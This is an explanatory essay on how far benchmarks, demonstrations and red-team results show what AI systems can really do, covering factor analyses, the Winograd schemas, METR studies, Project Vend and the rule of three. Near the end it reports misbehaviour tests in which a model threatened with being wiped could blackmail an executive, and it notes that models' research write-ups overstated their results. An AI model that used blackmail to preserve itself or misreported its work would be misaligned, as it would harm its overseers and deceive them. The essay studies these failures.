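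The share of variation explained by one factor is higher for language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. David Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. In Krakauer's own analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, one factor explained 90%.

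Some of that 90% reflects the passage of time. Later models generally score higher than earlier ones, so any two benchmarks will appear related. Krakauer therefore compared each score with the score expected of a model released on that date. After this adjustment, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71, and the factor still explained 77%, which is also what the formula gives. A model that does better in mathematics than its release date would predict usually does better in programming too.

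A language model's good result on one benchmark is a reason to expect good results on others that it has not yet been tested on. SHRDLU's success could never have provided such evidence, because the program would have scored zero on every test that was not about its blocks.

It is less clear what the factor consists of. Krakauer notes that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and try to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. Either practice could make scores rise together without any general ability to reason. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because the pattern looked more like accumulated knowledge than skill with new problems.

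There may also be more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study that found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) that were only moderately related. In Krakauer's data, the single factor weakened after reasoning models appeared in late 2024, though that comparison is based on only four models.

A common factor describes differences between models, but it does not guarantee that a strong model will pass a given new test. The three models that solved none of the hard puzzles in April 2026 were among the most capable at the time.

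A more serious objection is that benchmark results could agree with one another and still predict little about how well a model does other work. Nearly all benchmarks give the model self-contained questions with known answers. A model might be good at such questions in general, and so do well on all these benchmarks, yet be much worse at noticing that a customer's request leaves something out. More benchmarks of the same kind would make the evidence for the common factor seem stronger without testing this possibility.

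Human intelligence tests faced the same objection, and psychologists answered it by showing that *g* predicts how people do at school and at work. Correlations between the tests could not have established that. Answering the objection for language models also requires comparing their scores with how they do at real work.

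## What a benchmark score shows

Psychologists have long asked how a test score relates to life outside the test, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their terms. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions that produced it.

### Two ideas from psychology

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains construct validity by contrasting it with simpler ways of checking a test. In one example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. The employer can check the test just by comparing workers' scores with how well they do the job.

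That kind of check is not enough when a tester claims to measure anxiety or reasoning, because no single observation gives the true amount of either. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The tester then needs results that the two explanations predict differently. In this case, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. Together, these results support the anxiety explanation, although none would have settled the matter alone.

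In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal from external validity, as Donald Campbell had in 1957. An experiment has internal validity if the treatment caused the difference seen in that experiment. External validity concerns which other people, settings and measurements would show the same effect. Campbell and Stanley warned that nobody can completely settle the question of external validity, and that a feature which strengthens one kind of validity may weaken the other. For example, a test before a lesson lets a researcher measure how much pupils learn, but it may also make them pay more attention, so the lesson might work less well in a class that had no test.

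A benchmark can be a valid measure of an ability without being a valid predictor of performance outside the test. Tidy word problems might measure arithmetical reasoning accurately and still be a poor guide to how a model would handle a shoebox of receipts. Evidence that a test is valid for people may also not apply to models. A medical exam predicts something about future doctors partly because students who can answer the questions usually have other abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is confused. A language model may answer the same questions correctly without having those abilities.

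### From tests of people to tests of models

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that the best-known AI benchmarks of the time lacked construct validity as measures of general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

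They compared this museum with ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks. They thought the builders of such benchmarks had mostly chosen convenient tasks, without a theory of what seeing or understanding language consists of. They did not object to the shared tests that researchers had adopted in the 1980s for practical jobs such as transcribing speech, where the test closely resembled the job.

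A finite test can support conclusions about more than the items it contains. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand, because the pollster can say who the voters are and choose among them at random. Nobody has a comparable list of the tasks that make up language understanding, so it is hard to say what a fair sample of them would be.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is intended to measure. 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistical tests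 or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

The percentages are approximate because reviewers who checked the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies release without publishing them at a conference.

Bean and colleagues examined one benchmark in detail, GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic word problems. They judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They were more doubtful about treating the scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and calculation, and nobody had measured how much each contributed. Models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because of contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them had been in the training data.

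Even questions no model has seen can be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score would not show that a model could handle awkward ones.

### The Winograd schemas

In the preface to his thesis, Winograd asks how a computer would translate two sentences into French. In the first, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". In the second, they refuse it because "they advocated revolution". French has a masculine and a feminine word for "they", so the computer has to work out whether "they" means the councilmen or the women. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the answer depends on what councilmen are usually like.

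About forty years later, the computer scientist Hector Levesque made such pairs into a test of common sense and named it after Winograd. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) sets out the rules. In its first example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. "It" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Guessing therefore scores 50% on average, and so does any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun.

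Levesque and colleagues tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve from word associations. They rejected one in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A program could link "it" to the racecar just because people often write about racecars and speed together. They thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics about words could give the right answers for the sentences about the councilmen. They thought a program would need to apply background knowledge, which was what they meant by thinking.

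At the only competition, in 2016, six programs attempted 60 related pronoun problems, and the best got 58%. By November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on a standard set of 273 sentences, close to the human score of about 95%. The system was a language model trained first on a large body of general text and then on some 40,000 similar questions written by online workers. It replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and chose the version with the higher score.

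In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained a system of this kind and gave it 136 complete pairs. It got 89.7% of the individual sentences right, but both sentences right in only 79.4% of the pairs. These figures imply 28 wrong answers, each in a different pair. In every pair it failed, the model therefore chose the same noun both times, as if the changed word made no difference.

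Elazar and colleagues also deleted the two nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A person could only guess what "it" was, but the model still chose correctly between the two nouns 60.7% of the time. Some sentences must have contained clues that their writers had missed, or the model had seen them before. The model answered the trophy sentence correctly in this form, and writers on AI had quoted that sentence hundreds of times.

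These shortcuts do not explain most of the score. An earlier study found 37 sentences that a model could solve using word associations alone, such as one in which a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. When Elazar and colleagues left those out, the model still scored 89.5% on the rest.

They put more weight on the practice questions. Without that practice, every model they tried did worse than chance at getting both sentences in a pair right on the newer set. On the original schemas, however, the best model without practice got both right in 58% of pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. Their results therefore did not fully support their conclusion that models had learned almost no common sense from general text.

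Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the test's creators, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to mark but failed to measure common sense. The creators had assumed that a computer would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people use it to do so. The schemas also covered little of everyday life, with hardly anything on crafts or farming and only one example about what people believe about other people's beliefs. The creators had also decided not to ask for explanations, because explanations are hard to mark.

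Some people had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving the problem of understanding.

Hofstadter was right about the 2019 systems, which could resolve pronouns but could not hold a sensible conversation about a trophy. But training on vast amounts of text, the method that produced the first good scores, later led to models that can discuss a squirt gun offered in trade for a block. The 90% score was therefore a reasonable sign that the method was worth pursuing, even though it was a poor measure of what the 2019 model could do.

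### The same code, judged twice

Programming allows a direct comparison between a test and the work it represents. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, a model receives a report of a real problem in an open-source project and tries to fix it. Automated tests then check the new code. In a real project, the maintainers also read a proposed change before they accept it.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares how often an AI agent's code passes a project's tests with how often it is ready to merge. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge. The researchers checked each submission for faults in its main function, tests, documentation, formatting and general quality. Much of the code worked but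 lacked tests or did not meet the project's standards. One reader on the forum LessWrong cautioned against taking the exact numbers seriously because the study was so small.

A later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written changes. On average, the share they would have merged was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality, and others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

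Maintainers can make mistakes, so METR also had them review changes written by people and used the results to adjust the scores. For example, if maintainers accepted 70% of good human changes and 35% of an agent's, the agent's adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was only about half their benchmark score.

The result shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench does not mean that a model can resolve 60% of a project's problems unaided. The rejected changes may still have been useful. Human programmers normally revise a rejected change, and an agent might have done so successfully too.

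In early 2025, METR measured how much AI helped 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025), a talk by a METR researcher, contrasts this result with the rapid rise in benchmark scores over the same period.

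In Campbell and Stanley's terms, random assignment gave the trial good internal validity. Its external validity was limited because its participants were experts working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. A beginner, or an expert in an unfamiliar project, might have gained a lot from the same tools.

METR found the trial hard to repeat. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that programmers were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they expected AI to speed them up. Many also now ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on a single task less informative. Among programmers from the first trial, METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. If these programmers withheld the tasks on which AI helped most, the true saving was larger.

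### Work that is harder to score

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, differs more from the usual benchmark. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including product designs, animations and data analysis. People compared each AI submission with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

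Leading models were already solving most of SWE-bench's problems at that time. But much of the freelance work involved video, audio or three-dimensional design, and a programming score is weak evidence of skill in those areas. The 2.5% is the result for agents from October 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

More recent studies have tested AI models on research, where success is even harder to define. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI, then compared their methods with a recent human one that neither had seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method,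 so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but the contrast between the engineering and the results is informative because benchmarks mostly test engineering.

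There is also evidence that progress on easily scored tasks extends to other work. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its tasks, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

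METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. A gap between test scores and useful work can therefore persist while both rise, and a gap researchers measured in early 2025 is weak evidence of its size now.

### Questions without answers yet

Forecasting contests give some of the best evidence that AI systems can deal with the open world. The questions are about future events, so the answers cannot be in the training data, and the organisers cannot list everything that might affect the outcome.

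AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs it, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points.

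Metaculus scores forecasts logarithmically. If one side gives probability *p* to what actually happens and the other gives *q*, the first side leads by

> 100 × ln(*p*/*q*) points.

A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% compared with 50%. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.13% compared with 50%.

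A narrow system could hardly forecast elections, prices and wars this well by memorising old questions. The professional forecasters are also a demanding comparison. But part of the problem is still closed, because the organisers choose the question, set its deadline and specify how they will decide the answer, so the forecaster only has to supply a probability. Good forecasts about whether a company will launch a product on time are evidence of judgement about an open world, but not of the ability to manage the launch.

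### Making scores more predictive

A forecasting question is new to everyone, and other benchmarks can come close if their designers keep some tasks private or write new ones for each test. Bean and colleagues also recommend putting a distinctive string of characters in the test files, so that developers can find and remove copies from their training data. Changing the surface of a task also helps, as the disguised planning problems showed.

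Messier tasks make a test more like ordinary work. When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, it rated its longer tasks for "messiness", which included whether a task had unclear goals or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved on both at a similar rate. Scores on tidy tasks alone would therefore have shown about the right rate of improvement but overstated how well models did on messier tasks.

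A human baseline gives a score a meaning outside the benchmark. A score of 70% depends on how hard the designer made the tasks, whereas a time horizon of 27 hours is measured in human working time and can be compared with a working week. The comparison depends on who set the baseline. A programmer who has worked on a project for years may finish in an hour what would take an equally skilled newcomer a day, so the same model performance could give very different time horizons under the two baselines.

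Researchers can also combine many scores statistically. Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds a fault in each of the two usual methods. One looks for common factors in the scores but ignores the models' sizes, so the main factor it finds largely reflects size. The second estimates abilities from the scores and uses them, instead of size, to predict how models will do on other tasks. It treats every score as exact, so it also fits the errors in the scores. Kearns's own method assumes that size affects a model's abilities, and that those abilities produce the scores with some error. It predicted results on benchmarks left out of the calculation more accurately than the second method did. This does not yet connect the scores to real work, because the predicted results were also benchmark scores.

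Another approach describes what each task requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rate tasks on 18 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge or logical reasoning they need. A model's results at each level show how far its ability extends on that scale. In a simple version with one scale, a model of ability *a* succeeds on a task of demand *d* with probability

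> 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*a* − *d*))),

where *s* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. If *s* is 2 and the model's ability is 4, it succeeds on 88% of tasks at level 3, half of those at level 4 and 12% of those at level 5. A benchmark made up of level 3 tasks would give this model an excellent score, and a job made up of level 5 tasks would defeat it. Both results follow from the same ability, and anyone who had rated the job's demands could have predicted the second from the first.

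Zhou and colleagues found that their full method predicted success on individual questions better than programs trained to predict it directly from the text, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. Its predictions still depend on someone having thought of the right scales. For example, rating how hard the bugs in METR's study were to fix would not have predicted that maintainers would reject working code for its poor quality.

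## What a demonstration shows

Even a flawed benchmark shows how often a system failed, because a score of 60% means it didn't solve the other 40% of the tasks. But the audience at a demonstration usually doesn't learn how many attempts came before the successful one, how the presenters chose the cases, or how much they helped the system.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

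> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system succeeds 30% of the time, presenters who run it ten times have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one success to film. Even if it succeeds only 5% of the time, they need just 59 tries for a 95% chance.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a system succeeds 90% of the time or only 30%. If the presenters announce a single attempt beforehand, a success multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% rate by 0.9/0.3, or 3. If they can pick the best of ten attempts, a system with the 90% rate would almost certainly succeed at least once, and one with the 30% rate would do so 97% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds by only about 1.03.

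A live demonstration with one attempt rules out hidden retries during the event, but the presenters can still choose the case. A system that handles three subjects perfectly and fails on seven others will succeed in every demonstration if the presenters know which three to pick.

### How Winograd prepared the conversation

In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), two decades after his thesis, Winograd recalled that he had prepared SHRDLU's printed dialogue line by line. Other questions had "some probability" of being answered, and probably would be if they were close to a printed question in form and content. But nobody had tried to make the program good enough for a stranger to sit down and move blocks with it, and the pressure was for something to demonstrate instead. Winograd thought that AI had suffered from this pressure because it produced "Potemkin villages", programs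 that looked good in a demonstration but had too little behind them to work more generally.

Winograd's thesis set a much higher standard. Its basic criterion for the grammar's completeness was that a person who knew nothing about the system should be able to type any reasonable sentence within its vocabulary and expect the program to understand it.

The two accounts are partly compatible. The criterion was an aim for the grammar, while the interview was about the whole program. SHRDLU could parse a sentence correctly and still fail because it had no theorem for the action. But a newcomer would not care which part had failed, and understanding a sentence takes more than parsing it. If we read the criterion as a description of the finished program, it conflicts with the interview.

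Winograd had turned away from this kind of AI by the time of the interview, so he may have remembered SHRDLU's faults more readily than its strengths. The surviving source code is too incomplete to settle the matter.

Winograd could have found out in 1970 how well SHRDLU handled other people's sentences. He could have given ten newcomers the list of 200 words, let them type what they liked, and counted the sensible replies. The 44 printed inputs are no substitute for that test. With two sizes, three colours, two shapes and five relations, the pattern "Is the big red block behind the little green pyramid?" gives 12 × 5 × 12 = 720 questions. SHRDLU would probably have answered most of them, because it built their meanings from the same parts. It was more likely to fail on kinds of sentence that Winograd had not thought of, and newcomers would have supplied those.

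Preparation also changes what a long run of successes means. If a stranger had typed 44 unrehearsed inputs and SHRDLU had an independent 90% chance of handling each one, it would have got through all 44 only about 1% of the time. To have an even chance of doing so, it would have needed a success rate above 98% on each input. A flawless conversation with a stranger would therefore have been strong evidence of reliability. But Winograd could correct the program whenever a line failed and try the line again.

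There is nothing wrong with developing a program this way. A correction that makes one sentence work may also fix a hundred others or none, but a reader can't tell which from the printed conversation.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

The US government paid for a great deal of research on machine translation, and much of the early enthusiasm for it came from a single demonstration. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences judged the research a failure. Winograd discusses this research in the preface to his thesis, and in his view every project failed because the computer did not know what it was talking about.

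On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian into English at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty sentences onto cards, and the machine printed a translation of each within seconds. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the result "an unqualified success". Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" computers might be translating several languages in important fields. He also told journalists that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

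The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Each dictionary entry carried code numbers, which the rules used to choose between two possible English translations and to decide whether to reverse the word order. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle", and the program chose between them by checking the code on the ending that followed.

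IBM noted that the six rules covered every word in every sentence the machine received. The linguists had prepared the sentences, rules and dictionary for one another, which makes this coverage less impressive. When they tried the method by hand, they wrote the Russian sentences first and then worked out where to put the codes to produce the right English.

In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins (2004) considers whether the demonstration was a deception. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes." The program really did translate these, and with a larger dictionary it could have translated others on the same patterns. The remaining sentences, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech," depended on dictionary entries and codes that the linguists had designed for the occasion.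 Journalists preferred to print those, so newspaper readers saw the least representative part of a set that was already selected. No sentence in the set was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause.

The 1954 demonstration raised money. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the CIA gave Georgetown some $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million, through the National Science Foundation. A new team of more than twenty researchers studied the demonstration's coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

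One of them, A. F. R. Brown, worked on French in a way that would have made a more informative demonstration. Brown wrote procedures for one sentence, tried them on another, added whatever was missing and went on to a third. Each new sentence was a test that the program could fail, and a record of how often it failed would have shown whether the procedures were becoming more general.

The National Academies' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC, 1966) estimated that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years. The central chapter of its report, *The Present State of Machine Translation*, describes how, after eight years, people had to correct the Georgetown project's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than human ones. In a test of another system, people who read uncorrected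 machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower and 10% less accurate than people who read human translations.

The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging" and invited readers to compare the 1954 sentences with recent output. The earlier program had produced "The price of crude oil is determined by the market." A later version of the Georgetown system, given an article about space biology, translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" and left the word for rats untranslated.

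Hutchins objects that this comparison was invalid, because the 1954 program was a showcase for a small sample of sentences, while the later systems had to translate whole articles. He is right that the comparison does not show that the technology had got worse, but it does show that the quality of the 1954 output revealed little about how well machines could translate other text. The 1954 sentences read well largely because the linguists had chosen them, and the later systems did not have that advantage when they translated articles from Russian journals.

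ALPAC found no prospect of useful machine translation in the foreseeable future, and its report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996). Machine translation eventually became an everyday tool through programs that learned from huge collections of text instead of following hand-written codes. Dostert was right that a computer could translate, but wrong about how soon machine translation would be useful and how few rules it would take.

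### A video and a shop

Presenters can also hide the help they give. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its model Gemini appeared to chat aloud with a person about drawings and objects as they came into view. Google had given the model still images and typed prompts. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had shortened the replies and cut the delays. In one scene, a hand silently makes three gestures and the model recognises the game as rock, paper, scissors. In an accompanying post for developers, Google showed that the model had received the three pictures together, with a typed hint that they showed a game.

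The post supports the claim that Gemini could name a game from three photographs and a hint. The video suggested that it could also follow events as they happened and decide for itself what to comment on. Google's later models can hold spoken conversations about live video, but the 2023 video was not evidence that Gemini could do so then.

A demonstration is more informative when outsiders choose the cases and the presenters report what went wrong. Anthropic's *Project Vend* comes close to this. For about a month in early 2025, the company let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and texted with customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had already built a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench, and the shop tested how its results carried over to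 a physical business.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claude sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to anyone who pleaded for them. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, who got 25% off, it announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

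Claude also did some things well. It found suppliers for unusual products, started taking advance orders when a customer suggested it, and refused requests for harmful items. The shop was only partly real, since Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler without telling the model. But the customers were real people who chose what to ask for, and many of the losses began with their requests.

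Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. They had better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Money-losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable despite the chief executive.

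Some of the improvement may have come from the customers. Anthropic mentions that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so the later models faced less of the pressure that had ruined the first. They still had trouble with requests nobody had planned for. When an employee proposed fixing a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered months later, both models were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Wall Street Journal reporters talked the system into giving away its entire stock when Anthropic let them try it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

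In the simulation, models now make steady profits. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranks them by their bank balance after a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Averaging prevents one lucky year from deciding the ranking.

Andon Labs has also put AI models in charge of larger businesses, with mixed results. In Stockholm, it gave an AI agent a budget and full authority to run a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported on the first two weeks. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager and human staff. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the manager decided to dismiss an employee in August. By September, the shop had few customers and was losing money fast, according to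 the account that Slashdot summarised.

Someone who heard only about the café would view AI managers very differently from someone who heard only about the shop. Two businesses are too few to give a success rate, and a new café with an unusual manager may attract visitors who never return. The shop's losses show that good results in the simulation are not enough to predict that a real shop will make a profit. They don't prove that the simulation is misleading, since a staffed shop on a city street is a harder business to run than a vending machine.

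### Results that people can check

Some demonstrations need no inference to other cases, because the output is itself the achievement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of fast approximate methods. One consequence concerns dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known fast method always achieves at least about 88% of the best possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a noticeably higher share is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method.

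The proof checker Lean can verify a version of the proof. The proof would be just as correct if the model had written ten thousand faulty ones first, or if OpenAI had picked the conjecture from a long list because it looked the easiest. People who want to use the theorem need to know only that the formal statement matches the theorem they have in mind and that the proof passes Lean's check.

The attack on HAWK is similar. HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure this strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving 128 bits of strength would therefore cut the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps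 to about 2⁶⁴, roughly 18 billion billion times less. Other cryptographers could examine the attack, and HAWK's designers, who had good reason to look for a mistake, withdrew the scheme the next day.

The help a system received matters in deciding whom to credit. A researcher worked with Claude Mythos Preview on the HAWK scheme, and the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK is equally weak whoever had the crucial idea, but showing that a model can break such schemes on its own would require a record of what the researcher contributed.

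Both results are also much better evidence of general ability than an ordinary demonstration. Other people had set the problems, specialists had tried them, and no answer existed for the models to memorise. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A system that could only rearrange familiar proofs would rarely produce such a construction, so a single success is strong evidence of real mathematical ability, even if many failures came before it.

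Neither result gives a success rate. OpenAI would have made the same announcement whether its system had tried two famous problems or two hundred, and anyone predicting how it will do on the next one needs to know how many it tried. The HAWK attack is a good reason to expect that models will find flaws in other published schemes, because those schemes also have full public specifications and others can check the attacks. It is a weaker reason to expect models to be good at work whose results are harder to check.

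A system can be right less often if its answers can be checked reliably. If each attempt at a proof has only a 0.1% chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts will include at least one correct proof with probability above 99%. The same calculation shows why a selected demonstration is such poor evidence, but selection is sensible here because the checker rejects the failures, which use only computing time. A shopkeeper cannot discard failures this way. Claude, for example, could not undo its sales of tungsten cubes at a loss.

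## What a red-team result shows

Red-teamers often make many attempts and report only those that worked. For some purposes this is as sound as generating thousands of proofs and keeping the one that is correct. If a tester needs 5,000 attempts to get dangerous advice out of a chatbot, the chatbot still gave it, and its developer has a fault to fix.

People use "red-team success" for two different results. In a misbehaviour test, the testers succeed if they get a model to do something it should not, such as deceive its user. In an attack test, the model plays the attacker and succeeds if it achieves a goal such as taking over a computer network the testers built.

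If a model attempts blackmail once in a misbehaviour test, the result shows that this failure can occur, but not that the model is good at blackmail. To find out how often the failure occurs, testers have to count failures over a defined range of situations. To find out what a model tends to do unprompted, which researchers call its propensity, they need situations that do not push it towards the bad behaviour. An attack test measures capability, which is what a model can do under the conditions of the test. If a model breaks into a network on instruction, that does not show that it tends to do so unasked. An attack result supports a claim about real targets only if they resemble the test targets in the ways that matter.

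### What it means to find nothing

A single failure refutes the claim that a model never behaves in a certain way. A search that finds no failures does not prove the claim, because testers can try only some of the possible situations. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures at all is

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers who see no failures in *n* independent trials can estimate an upper limit for the failure rate *p* by finding the value that would give a 5% chance of that result. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

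A 1% failure rate is high for a widely used model. A model that has a million conversations a day would fail in 10,000 of them. To bring the upper limit on that rate down to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If a model treats 300 rewordings of one question alike, they amount to little more than one trial. The limit also applies only to situations like those the testers sampled. People who want a model to misbehave will look for situations outside that sample, as researchers did to find KataGo's weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on one of its models, acknowledges in a revision that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

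Success in a red-team test shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more time, better tools or a person's help.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known misbehaviour test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed models from several developers in a simulated company. In one version, the model read and answered emails, and its stated goal was to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was about to wipe it and that Kyle, who had authority over the wipe, was having an affair. The model could accept the decision, raise objections or threaten to expose Kyle.

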